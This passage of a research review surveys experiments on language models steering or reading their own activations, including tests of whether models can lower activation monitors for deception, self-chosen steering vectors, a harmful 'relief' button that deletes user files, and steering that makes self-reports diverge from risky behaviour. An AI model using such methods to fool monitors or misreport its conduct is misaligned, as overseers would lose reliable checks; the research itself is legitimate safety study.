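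Three of the ten models showed an effect. By turn 30, the objective difference was 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. The other seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero. The effect appeared within a few turns and lasted in the two Qwen models, but emerged only near the end in Gemma. In both Qwen models, almost all of it came from readouts two thirds of the way through the network, and readouts at one third hardly changed.

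The drop from the first experiment is larger than the difference between 24 and 0.4 points, because Gemma's 24 points measure its success under one instruction, while the 0.4 points are the sum of the effects of both instructions.

These small effects are probably real, since they remain after averaging over 42 readouts and 40 sentences. Their cause is less clear. The objective difference removes any effect of random scores that is the same under both instructions, but Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that random scores have different effects depending on the goal. They also don't know how the numbers in the conversation influence the activations. They avoid calling the effect introspection because they did not test whether the model represents its own states as such.

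The result is compatible with Aoki and colleagues' findings. Both teams tested Qwen3-32B, which showed no control in one study and very little in the other, and the three models that showed an effect are all newer than any Aoki and colleagues used. However, newer models mostly did worse in Kowalski and colleagues' copying task, so they are not better at every kind of control. Following an instruction to think about bread may be a different ability from learning from an unexplained score.

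The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair. The volunteers with the disc had around 320 trials over two days for each pattern. Li and colleagues point out that training over hours or days allows lasting changes in the connections between neurons, which correspond roughly to changes in a model's weights. In all three studies, the weights stayed fixed and the model could learn only within a single conversation. Fine-tuning a model on its scores would be closer to the volunteers' training.

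### Trying to lower a monitor's score

Controlling a random direction in its activations would not help a model avoid oversight, so Baldelli and colleagues repeated the fixed-sentence test with six activation monitors as the readouts. These monitors flagged false statements, deception, negative sentiment, negative emotion, immoral acts and formal style. Given one sentence that a monitor should flag and one that it should not, it scored the first higher between 71% and 97% of the time, depending on the monitor. The deception monitors did worst.

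The team used sentences that the monitor already flagged. In one, a pet shop salesperson assured a customer that an unhealthy breed of dog lived unusually long. The model had to give this answer on each of 20 turns while trying to lower or raise the monitor's score. In half the sessions, the prompt named the concept and suggested a strategy, such as directing attention to something unrelated to the deception.

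Averaged over the six monitors, none of the eight models lowered the scores when instructed to. Only Qwen3.5-27B had a positive objective difference, of about one point from turn 6 onwards, which came from raising the score. As in the invented example, real scores raised the reading under both instructions, but more when the goal was a high score. This fits the asymmetry that Kowalski and colleagues found between strengthening a concept and suppressing it.

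If anything, models controlled the score less well when they knew what the monitor detected. Qwen3.5-27B showed an effect only when the prompt kept the concept hidden. Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B had negative objective differences of up to a point, mostly in sessions that named the concept. In those sessions, trying to lower the score tended to raise it. The mention of deception alone can't explain this, because the control sessions mentioned it too. The real scores must have contributed, but the experiment doesn't show how. In the earlier fixed-sentence test, explaining the readout made no difference to the two Qwen models, but Gemma-4-31B showed its small effect at the last turn only when it was given the explanation.

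The final experiment tested whether models do better when they can think about their strategy first. Over ten turns, the models reasoned for up to 2,048 tokens before each repetition of the fixed sentence, and the monitor scored only that sentence. No model showed lasting control, and the results were noisier, with uncertainties of several points. For Qwen3.5-27B, the objective difference reached 5 points in the early turns but was negative from turn 7 onwards. Most of the other models went in the wrong direction.

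The published example of this reasoning contains little strategy. Qwen3.5-27B had to repeat a false statement about a comic book character and had just received a score of 34. It first wrote that 34 was fairly low but not 0, then went back over the instruction to repeat the statement exactly.

Three of the results for individual monitors did last. When Qwen3.5-27B was not told the concept, it had a persistent positive objective difference on deception and sentiment without reasoning, and on truthfulness with reasoning. The eight models, six monitors, two kinds of prompt and two experiments gave 192 combinations, so a few could easily look persistent by chance. But all three came from the model that had also shown the largest effect in the earlier test, which is a little suspicious if they were due to chance.

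Several things limit what we can infer from these failures. In a preliminary check, another language model judged that the models were willing to do the task on only 86% of turns, so some of them may not have been trying. The weaker monitors might also have missed a real change. For example, if a deception monitor responds partly to surface features of the text, a model could weaken its representation of deception without changing the score much. Baldelli and colleagues also tested only open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, and none of the three teams tested the strongest proprietary models.

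A more immediate problem with the monitors is that their scores for the same sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the model was shown real or random scores. The drift cancels out of the objective difference, so it doesn't affect the conclusions about control. But a developer who sets an alarm at a fixed score can't subtract the drift this way, and in a long, repetitive conversation it could move a sentence's score across the threshold even if the model isn't trying to influence the monitor.

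## Giving models steering vectors as tools

In the neurofeedback experiments, a model had to work out how to change its own activations, and it could barely do so when its words were fixed. With a steering tool, ordinary software changes the activations, but the model still has to choose a suitable vector, apply it at a sensible strength and judge whether the steering helped.

### A feature that Kimi K2 could steer

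The earliest experiment of this kind appears to be in *Persistence and Introspection of Emotion Features*, which Scott Sauers, Janus, Antra Tessera and a co-author called Imago published in April 2026. Janus and Tessera founded Anima Labs, a research institute in San Francisco that studies language models as possible minds. The team gave Kimi K2, a very large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, a tool that immediately steered an SAE feature in its own activations. Kimi could call the tool as often as it liked, and the team encouraged it in the prompt to experiment. It then rated how it felt when steered, compared with its baseline, on a scale from 0 to 100. The team told it to ignore the emotional subject matter of the text and infer its own internal state.

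Steering a model of this size while it writes is practical. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations overnight from a related trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Goodfire's engineers trained an SAE on those activations and could then turn features up or down while the model was reasoning.

Kimi's score is harder to interpret. Kimi had been told to ignore the topic of its text, but nothing prevented it from using the text. Because Kimi called the tool itself, it might also have reported the effect it expected. A tool that secretly did nothing in some runs would help separate these possibilities, and UK AISI used such a tool two months later.

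### Forty vectors and an off switch

Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of UK AISI ran most of their experiments in two or three days at a hackathon. AI wrote much of the code, and Black and Bloom warn that some of the work is rough. They were mainly curious, but they also see self-steering as a crude case of an AI choosing how to modify itself, which might give early signs of how models will handle more serious versions of that choice. The code is open, and the full logs are available at *Machinic Psychopharmacology* (2026).

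They gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B the following vectors.

| Category | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 10 | calm, curious, blissful, melancholic, desperate |
| Cognitive states | 6 | focused, creative, dumbed_down, dissociated, ego_death |
| Real drugs | 9 | caffeine, LSD, fentanyl |
| Drugs from novels and films | 4 | soma, spice |
| Drugs invented by the blogger Scott Alexander | 7 | protozosin, luciperidone |
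| Attitudes and fixations | 4 | honest, sycophantic, golden_gate, goblins |

The drug names mean less than they seem to. The team made the "fentanyl" vector from stories Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote whose narrator was on fentanyl, so the vector captures how a language model depicts the drug. For an invented drug such as protozosin, Claude had no real effects to describe.

In the free-play experiment, a model could explore all 40 vectors freely. It applied a vector by calling one tool with a name and a dose, and another tool cleared all active steering. The prompt called the vectors "drugs" in some runs, "cognitive aids" in others and "vectors" in the rest. Each version also had a placebo arm, in which the model had the same tools but the software added nothing to its activations.

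In early runs, models often steered themselves so strongly that they could no longer call the tool for clearing the steering, and they got stuck in repetitive and sometimes distressing loops. This can happen because a model writes its commands using the same activations that it is steering. The team therefore added a separate monitor, which they called a "trip sitter" after the person who stays sober to look after someone taking drugs. The monitor cleared the steering the first time a model's text broke down and ended the session if it happened again.

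In any self-steering system, an edit could damage the model's ability to undo its edits, so letting it undo them is not a sufficient safeguard. Limiting the steering strength would help, but UK AISI found that models combined vectors, so the limit would have to apply to their total strength.

### What the models chose

Both models chose "creative", "focused" and "curious" most often, each about twice as often as any other vector. They also tended to choose these vectors one after another. "Curious" followed "creative" 127 times across the two models, 2.2 times as often as expected from its overall popularity. After correction for multiple tests, 23 of the 181 ordered pairs were significant, although some of these pairs occurred only a few times. For example, "geonexperine" followed "protozosin" just four times, and the two names are next to each other in the team's list.

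The first time a model chooses a vector, it can base the choice only on the vector's name. We would therefore expect a model trained to be a helpful assistant to prefer "creative" to "krokodil", whatever the vectors do. The UK AISI researchers likewise describe the first picks as reflecting the models' prior attitudes to the names.

The steering itself affected the smaller model's choices. Negative vectors, such as "melancholic" and "dissociated", made up about three times as large a share of Qwen3-8B's choices with real steering as with the placebo. A test that shuffled the labels "real" and "placebo" across sessions gave p < 0.0001. For Qwen3-32B, the share hardly changed (p = 0.40). Black and Bloom suggest that the smaller model might like the negative vectors or might be testing whether they cancel out the positive ones, but they don't know the reason.

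Steering may also have simply made the 8B model less selective. About 38% of the vectors were negative, so a model choosing at random would pick negative ones 38% of the time. Models usually prefer positive names, which keeps their share of negative picks lower, but that share would rise towards 38% if a model became less selective. A hypothetical rise from 8% to 24%, for example, would triple the share but leave it below chance. Another possibility is that a vector made from melancholy stories makes melancholy words more likely, including the word "melancholic" in the next command. The placebo arm can't rule out either explanation, because it has no steering. To test them, the team would need an arm with random vectors under the same names.

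Repeat doses might be better evidence of preference than first doses, since the model has by then been under the vector's influence. The UK AISI researchers call repeat dosing closer to a revealed preference, but note that a model might also take more because the first dose was too weak. Qwen3-8B took repeat doses far more often than Qwen3-32B, and it took more repeat doses of "melancholic" than of several positive vectors.

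Some of the repeat dosing in free play could also be a side effect of steering, because the vectors stayed active after each dose and a later experiment suggests that steered models tend to repeat their last choice. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) steered fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with a vector for pain and had them press one of two buttons after each message. One button promised to relieve the model's pain but also did some harm, such as deleting the user's files. In some trials it turned off the steering, and in others the steering continued. The two larger models pressed the same button again in 24% to 72% of trials if the steering had stopped, and in 88% to 97% if it had not. This gap may not mean that the models stopped asking for relief once they got it, because steering the 32-billion-parameter model with random directions produced a gap of 52 percentage points,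 almost as large as the 58 points for pain. Apparently the model tended to repeat its last choice while it was being steered in any direction.

### Acting intoxicated

Models in the placebo arm often behaved as if the vectors were working. The UK AISI researchers published examples in which Qwen3-32B pretended to be intoxicated in a very human way, although its activations had not been steered. With real steering, Qwen3-8B adopted the persona of a synapse after using "dissociated", "LSD" and other vectors. The placebo transcripts show that such strange behavior is not good evidence that steering had a dramatic effect.

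Role-play can also lower a model's measured ability. In *LLMs on Drugs*, Doudkin (2025) gave GPT-5-mini 100 science questions with a sentence telling it that it was on a drug, but didn't steer it. Accuracy was 45% in the sober condition, 30% for cannabis, 21% for cocaine, 19% for LSD and 10% for alcohol. Much of the drop came from answers that didn't give a letter, of which there were 21 when the model was sober and 60 on "alcohol". When it did give a letter, it was right on 45 of 79 questions sober (57%) and 10 of 40 on "alcohol" (25%), so the missing letters may not explain the whole drop. These subsets could differ in difficulty, though, and Doudkin tested only one model. The result still shows why an experiment with a vector called "alcohol" needs a placebo, since a model may do worse because of the word.

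### Identifying a vector without its name

UK AISI tested whether the models could recognise a vector from its effects by replacing its name with the label "d1". In one version, the models could write freely while steered and then describe what the vector did. Keeping the steered KV cache gave them almost no advantage over clearing it. The text they had written may already have revealed everything they could work out about the vector, or it may not have helped in either condition.

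The stricter version prevented the models from writing anything under steering. The researchers prefilled a conversation in which the model took the vector, replied with an empty pair of braces and cleared the effects. The software steered the tokens between taking the vector and clearing it. The model then saw ten lettered options, each a name with a description, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to the correct letter. When they repeated this with the steering removed from the cache, the scores were close to the 10% expected from guessing.

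With the cache kept, the score was 8.2 percentage points higher for Qwen3-8B and 14.3 points higher for Qwen3-32B. The larger gain came from runs with a prompt from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues containing arguments that models can introspect. The prompt accounted for 4.5 of the 14.3 points, so the gain without it was about 10. In the best condition, then, the 32B model gave the correct answer a probability of roughly 24%.

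Even this modest result may be slightly inflated, because the team measured it at doses chosen to favour identification. They had set each vector's default dose by running a small identification experiment and choosing the dose at which the models did best before their text deteriorated. As in the earlier experiments with numbered lists, the cache might also have affected the model's choice without the model recognising any change in its state.

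Some vectors were much easier to identify than others. For Qwen3-32B, the average gain was 16 to 20 points for emotions, cognitive states, real drugs and drugs from novels and films, but only about 5 points for Alexander's invented drugs and for the attitudes and fixations. "Luciperidone" was the only vector for which keeping the cache made the larger model worse. Vectors that were easy for one model tended to be easy for the other, with a correlation of 0.58 across the 40 vectors.

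Qwen3-8B gained about 14 points on positive vectors but only 5 on negative ones. This fits poorly with the idea that it returned to "melancholic" because it liked the effect. In free play it could see the vector's name, so it didn't need to identify the vector, but liking the effect itself would presumably require some sensitivity to it.

### Maths problems

A useful self-steering model would choose a vector because it helped with a task. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical model that cooperates with a vector much as a person with ADHD cooperates with Adderall. UK AISI tested a similar idea on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, using a shorter list of vectors intended mainly to improve productivity.

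In about 1,000 runs, the models never chose to use the vectors, though the team tried presenting them in several ways. When the prompt required steering, the models complied almost every time, usually choosing vectors such as "focused" or "creative". Qwen3-8B's accuracy then fell by as much as 42 percentage points. Qwen3-32B stayed at 82% to 84%, about the same as without the tools.

The models were therefore right to avoid the tools, but they may not have had a good reason for doing so. They had no earlier runs to learn from, and a model solving a simple maths problem has little reason to call an unfamiliar tool.

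The results also don't rule out that self-steering can improve reasoning, because the vectors may have been unsuitable. The "focused" vector came from stories with a focused narrator, and writing like a focused person is different from solving a problem correctly. Lu and colleagues got a large improvement on maths problems with a vector made from the model's own quick, correct solutions. If the menu had included such a vector, forced use might have helped. A model choosing for itself would still have needed some way to know that this vector was better than the "focused" one, and it could not have learned that from the names alone.

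### A user who rejects every answer

The models did use the tools voluntarily in a task that UK AISI designed to be frustrating. A simulated user gave the model a maths problem and rejected its answer five times, whether or not the answer was right. Some of the problems were impossible. The user's tone was neutral, aggressive, sarcastic or disappointed, and the team ran 75 sessions for each combination of model, tone and type of problem.

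The user's tone mattered most. Qwen3-8B steered itself in about 10% of sessions with a neutral or aggressive user, but in up to 68% (51 of 75) with a sarcastic one. Qwen3-32B stayed below 10% with every tone. Black and Bloom call this self-medication, but that is doubtful. If distress drove the behaviour, an aggressive user should increase it too, and aggression had no clear effect. Perhaps something in the sarcastic wording led the model to treat using the tools as a reasonable response.

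Qwen3-8B's choices were also unusual. "Focused" and "creative" were popular again, but its second most common choice was "dumbed_down", which it had almost never chosen in free play. It also took "ego_death" fairly often. The UK AISI researchers suggest that "dumbed_down" might work as a cognitive off switch under pressure. However, the menu was much shorter than in free play. The team had deliberately included these two as odd choices among the productivity vectors, so there were few other alternatives to productivity vectors. The mandatory maths runs are a better comparison. The models mostly took productivity vectors in those runs, which gives some support to the idea that the rejections changed what the 8B model chose.

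The transcripts rarely show why a model took a vector. In one of the clearer cases, a user doubted Qwen3-8B's claim that a problem was impossible, and the model took the "honest" vector and repeated the claim a little more bluntly. The vector's name fits the situation so well that the model might have done the same with a placebo.

### Tools without descriptive names

Randomly assigning vectors to names would be a good way to separate the effect of a tool's name from the effect of its steering. If models chose "focused" just as often when it applied the melancholy vector, the name would explain the choice. Cameron Berg and Caspar Kaiser instead removed the descriptive names in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They told OLMo-2-32B, an open model, that one tool applied an "adjustment" to its processing and that it could learn the effect only by trying the tool. Another tool cleared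 any adjustment.

Each conversation began with two ordinary turns and two steered turns, to show the model how steering affected its replies. The model then had access to the tools for eight turns. The first of these was unsteered, but from the second onwards the software applied the vector unless the model intervened. The vector pointed towards positive states such as contentment or, with its sign reversed, towards negative ones such as dread. The researchers ran 200 conversations per condition and used 16 random directions as controls.

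The model removed strong negative steering on about 35% of turns and half-strength negative steering on about 21%. It removed random directions on about 7% of turns and positive steering on 4% to 5%. Descriptive names can't explain these differences, because the tools and their descriptions were the same in every condition. A general tendency to remove any disturbance can't explain them either, since the model seldom removed the random directions.

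The model made little use of positive steering, though. On the first, unsteered turn with the tools, it applied the adjustment in 13.5% of conversations after positive steering and in 10% when the earlier turns had not been steered, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.35). This somewhat eases the worry that a self-steering model would neglect its work to keep itself in a pleasant state. But the result comes from one model that had little time to learn what the tool did.

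The removals don't necessarily show that the model responded to its internal state. Negative steering can also change what a model writes, and a model that has just written something gloomy or confused might call a reset tool in response to that text. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* acknowledges that this experiment does not separate the two explanations. In one published conversation, the model wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences and was "reset and ready to assist", and it called the reset tool in the same reply. It isn't clear whether the internal state or the wording led to the call.

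Tagliabue and colleagues, who include Berg, found no sign that models seek relief from a pain vector. When their 32-billion-parameter model could choose between relieving its pain without a penalty and flipping a switch connected to nothing, it chose relief 86% of the time without steering, 81% under a random direction and only 56% under the pain vector. If the model had been trying to escape the state, it should have chosen relief most often under the pain vector. The team also gave released models a reset tool with no description, much like Berg and Kaiser's, and again found no relief-seeking at the strength used in the main experiment. They had written in an earlier title that models "act to relieve" harm directed at them, but in the October 2026 version they wrote only that models "act on it".

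The two sets of results may be compatible, since they come from different models and different vectors. Berg and Kaiser contrasted positive states with negative ones, while Tagliabue and colleagues tried to isolate pain by subtracting what it shares with fear and other negative emotions. A model might respond to general negativity but not to what remains after this subtraction. Steering can also disrupt a model's ability to choose sensibly, so a low rate of relief-seeking does not prove that the state would have no effect on the model's choices if that ability were intact.

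There is still good evidence that steering changed Qwen3-8B's choices in free play, but much less evidence that the model was trying to feel better. A test of self-medication would need the frustrating user, tools with uninformative names, random vectors and a sham version of each tool. It should also measure whether tool use falls after a vector has had its intended effect.

### The welfare of the models

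In some early experiments, UK AISI researchers steered models without giving them a choice. The "desperate" vector made the models seem confused, helpless and frightened. Black and Bloom write that they were uncomfortable with this, although they are very uncertain whether current models have any moral status.

In response, they made steering optional in most experiments, but still imposed it in the identification test. They also used the monitor to interrupt harmful loops. For future work, they suggest making steering optional in every experiment, giving models a tool to end the session, and interviewing them afterwards about what it was like. They think researchers should be more cautious with later models that seem more likely to be conscious.

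The experiments reveal weaknesses in some of these precautions. A model that chooses "melancholic" from a list may be unable to predict what the vector will do to it, so its agreement doesn't mean much. It may also agree to a first dose and then be unable to stop. Like the tool for clearing the vectors, a tool for ending the session would fail if the model could no longer write a valid command. An outside monitor is more dependable here, but one that looks only for broken text would miss a model that was coherent but distressed.

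Interviews would be difficult to interpret too, since models described effects even when they had taken a placebo. Denials of feelings are no more reliable. Tagliabue and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 denied having feelings in all eight test replies before they fine-tuned it to stop doing so, and in none of eight afterwards. Because training changed the answers, they don't show whether either version was right about itself.

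The same team's fake relief button raises a more serious version of the concern. If a pain vector did produce suffering, leaving it on after the model had asked for relief would be cruel, and the experiments involved tens of thousands of trials in total. But without the fake button, the team would have had no comparison for the trials in which relief was real. Making the same comparison under random directions showed that the apparent search for relief was mostly repetition. Researchers who want to reduce this risk could begin with random directions and mild doses, and use distress vectors only if those tests leave the question open.

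## Using internal signals to correct confidence and bias

When UK AISI's models had to choose their own steering vectors for maths problems, the smaller one did much worse and the larger one gained nothing. Steering works better when the person building the vector already has the right answers. Researchers have used it to make stated confidence more accurate, to shrink racial and gender gaps in simulated hiring decisions, and to make models agree with users less readily. In all of these studies, a researcher or a fixed algorithm chose the edit, so they show what a self-steering model might gain by choosing well but don't test whether it would.

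### What calibration measures

A model is *well calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives at 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE), which groups answers into bins by confidence:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

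The *Brier score* compares confidence with correctness one answer at a time. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence from 0 to 1 and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better on both measures.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, a gap of 20 points between confidence and accuracy. Steering its stated confidence down to 72% cuts the gap to 2 points, but the 70 right answers and the 30 wrong ones still have the same stated confidence, so a user can't tell which to check. A more useful model would state lower confidence for answers that are more likely to be wrong.

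| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 100 answers | 20 points | 0.25 |
| 72% on all 100 answers | 2 points | 0.21 |
| 90% on 60 answers (54 right) and 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 points | 0.15 |

### The same dose for every answer

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, had two 3-billion-parameter models answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. To find what inflated the ratings, the team replaced wrong answers in the conversation with correct ones, and the model often became less confident. They traced this drop to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, and averaged the change in the outputs of the top ten. They then subtracted this average change while the model gave its rating, using the same strength for every question.

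On the question set PopQA, the best steering strength cut Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) from 57.0 points to 2.0 and Qwen's from 49.2 to 11.1. The gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions, where Qwen's ECE fell only from 28.1 to 18.8. The researchers chose the components, the direction and the strength.

Their results also show the problem from the worked example. Raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced Llama's ECE on PopQA from 6.3 points to 2.0 but worsened its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The higher strength probably reduced the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

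A control experiment suggests that this happens because these components respond to whether the model has committed to an answer, and hardly at all to whether the answer is correct. When the team replaced the model's answer with a different wrong answer, or with an irrelevant one such as "board game" for somebody's occupation, the preference for high ratings fell about as much as when they replaced it with the correct answer.

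*Platt scaling*, a much simpler method, also did better than steering. It fits a curve that converts stated confidence into a probability, using a set of answers already marked right or wrong, and needs no access to activations. In all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report, it gave a lower ECE than the best steering dose, such as 1.6 points against 10.3 for Qwen on one question set. They present steering mainly as evidence about the mechanism, which seems right. There is little reason to let a model edit its own activations if the aim is only to correct average confidence.

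### A different dose for each question

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly, using its activations just before it began to answer. For the training data, they had each model attempt every question 50 times and measured the share of correct attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated with measured accuracy at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence that the model would state. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, so the activations contained information about accuracy that had little to do with the model's stated confidence.

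Miao and Ungar then connected the two with an algorithm.

1. The probe estimates how likely the model is to get a question right, for example 40%.
2. The algorithm looks up the steering strength that produced an average rating of 40% on earlier questions.
3. Software steers the model at that strength while it rates its confidence, without solving the problem.

On a set of math problems, this reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 14.9 points to 3.7 for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. The models' stated confidence now varied with question difficulty, which a single steering strength could not achieve.

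Rating confidence in a separate run mattered. When the models solved the problem and rated their confidence in the same response, the directions for confidence and accuracy were partly opposed at some layers, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. Steering confidence in that setting also made the solutions less accurate. A model that adjusts its own confidence while it works could therefore make its answers worse.

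Once the probe has made its estimate, the algorithm doesn't use the model's judgement. Steering is hardly necessary either, because software could show the user the probe's 40% directly. Miao and Ungar didn't include this option in their main comparison. Steering might still help if it made the model's wording and later decisions fit the new estimate, but they measured only the rating.

The timing of the edit may matter too. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used steering and found that a model computes its confidence next to the answer, before the prompt asks for a rating. If a model corrected its confidence only when a user asked about it, it would be changing its report of an assessment it had already made.

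### Does the probe read the truth or the model's opinion?

A model usually judges its right answers to be right and is less confident in its wrong ones. A probe trained to recognise correct answers could therefore be detecting the model's judgement rather than correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated the two by collecting right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. A probe that detects correctness should score the rejected right answers higher than the endorsed wrong ones.

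Lu fitted directions on maths questions and tested them on film questions, and vice versa, in four models. In all eight tests, a direction fitted only to correctness labels tended to give higher scores to the wrong answers that the model endorsed. Lu did not edit the models' activations, but using these scores to steer confidence would tend to keep a model confident when it is wrong and sure of its answer.

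Lu selected cases where the model's judgement was firm but either mistaken or needlessly harsh, so the study doesn't show how often a probe would mislead in ordinary use. Miao and Ungar's probe, unlike Lu's, takes its reading before the model answers. Their probe would still be worth testing on the same kind of conflict, since overconfident mistakes are the most important ones for calibration to correct.

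### Inside knowledge of being right

The case for self-steering would be stronger if a model's activations gave it information about its chances of being right that other models lack. Earlier evidence suggested otherwise. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reported that a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama's answers were correct.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, thought that such comparisons might hide a real advantage. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. One probe read that model's activations as it processed the question, and the others read different models' activations on the same question. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

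Over the full test sets, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its success better than another model's activations did. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a probe on Llama could do well at predicting Qwen's success by predicting Llama's. When the same probes were tested only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations gave better predictions in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of factual questions, but no advantage in maths.

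The factual advantage grew in deeper layers, which fits the idea that it reflects whether the model has recalled a particular fact. The difficulty of a maths problem depends more on the problem than on the model, and another model can represent that difficulty equally well.

The advantage was also small. When Ashuach and colleagues added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison, the advantage averaged over layers never exceeded 0.034 in AUC. They made no edits, and their probes had to be trained on answers marked right or wrong. The results show that a decoder can find some private information about factual recall, but not that a model can use it unaided.

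### Strengthening one answer over another

Steering can also change the answer itself. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues gave models false claims, such as that the capital of France is New York, and measured how strongly the true and false answers showed up in the models' activations. They inserted an activation into a separate prompt that asked the model to describe it, then checked whether the description named the true or false answer. They repeated this across layers and reasoning steps.

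The balance between the two answers shifted as expected. In Gemma, for example, the false answer was stronger when the prompt attributed it to an encyclopedia than to an anonymous Reddit post. When the researchers amplified a chosen answer, the model's final decision changed as intended in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases.

This is a powerful way to correct a false answer, provided somebody knows which answer is false. The method can also amplify false answers. A model that chose which answer to amplify would probably strengthen the one it already favoured, making a confident mistake harder to correct.

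### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

A single decision rarely reveals bias, because a model may have a good reason to reject any particular job candidate. Bias appears only when researchers compare many pairs of similar candidates. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen résumés that differed in signs of race and gender. With simple prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed little bias. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

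To correct this in the open models, Karvonen and Marks found a direction u for each attribute by comparing average activations for the two groups in a separate, artificial dataset. They then set every activation's reading along u to the midpoint b between the two group averages:

h' = h + (b − h·u)u.

If the group averages along u were 2 and −1, every activation would end up with a reading of 0.5. Adding the same vector to every activation would instead move both groups equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. Setting the readings to zero damaged some models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

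The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5% in every case, and usually to below 1%. It also worked when the models inferred race from a college named on an otherwise anonymous résumé. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by less than 0.5% in Gemma-2 and Mistral and by 1% to 3.7% in the Gemma-3 models. The researchers chose the attributes and used a fixed formula to make the edit.

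A model would have had trouble recognising that it needed this edit. When Karvonen and Marks had models explain their reasoning before deciding, the explanations sounded neutral even when the decisions were biased. The edit also requires someone to think of every relevant attribute in advance. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found demographic effects in every model family it tested, including a penalty for disabled candidates. An edit for race and gender probably would not remove that penalty.

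One possible argument for letting the model decide when to apply the edit is that a permanent edit would also hide a patient's sex in medical questions where it affects the diagnosis. The model could leave the edit off in those cases. However, a developer could get most of this benefit by turning the edit on only in hiring software, without relying on the model to detect its own bias.

### Less flattery, and less agreement with the truth

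Sycophancy is harder to isolate, since agreeing with a user is often correct. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) presented Llama-3-8B with both sides of 25 topics. The model tended to agree both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, which is good evidence of sycophancy. Buchan made a vector from the difference between activations before disagreement and before agreement, then added it to the model's activations while it answered.

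Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89%, and agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14%. The usual test would have missed this side effect because it only measures whether the model stops agreeing with opinions or false claims. The activations for the two kinds of agreement were clearly different, but the steering vector overlapped equally with both.

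*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for Qwen. Steering with vectors for sceptic and judge personas reduced sycophancy, and the model still gave the correct fact on all 16 test claims, eight true and eight false. The test is too small to rule out Buchan's side effect, because even if steering spoiled 14% of answers to true claims, the model would still get all eight right about 30% of the time. In both studies, the researchers rather than the models chose the vectors.

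Models that grade written work also tend to be biased toward their own writing, even when they don't know who wrote it. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reversed up to 97% of unjustified preferences using researcher-made vectors, which worked better than prompting or preference training. The researchers relied on judges from other model families to decide which preferences were unjustified. A self-steering model would need similar help, because the bias it was trying to remove could also affect how it judged the result.

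### Why a model can't check an edit by questioning itself

The obvious way for a model to check an edit is to answer questions about whether it has changed. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether such answers match behaviour. They steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from taking risks. They measured behaviour with two gambling tasks (turning over cards and inflating a balloon) and self-report with two questionnaires.

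The team compared vectors from four kinds of source. The table gives the typical size of each effect as a multiple of the variation produced by random directions. The team counted only effects larger than 3.5 times that variation.

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 6.2 | 6.9 or 33.4, depending on the questionnaire |
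| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Descriptions of people changed only what the models said about themselves, while vectors from the models' choices changed only what the models did. The task instructions seemed to affect both what the models said about themselves and what they did, but much of the effect on choices came from cues such as a preference for larger numbers. Removing these cues from the vectors left only 32% of the effect on choices.

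The directions that changed choices and those that changed self-report were nearly perpendicular, so the team could combine them freely. When the team added one of each with matching signs, choices and self-report shifted the same way in 91% of cases. When the team reversed the self-report direction, they shifted in opposite ways in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Steering can therefore make a model describe itself as more cautious while it takes more risks.

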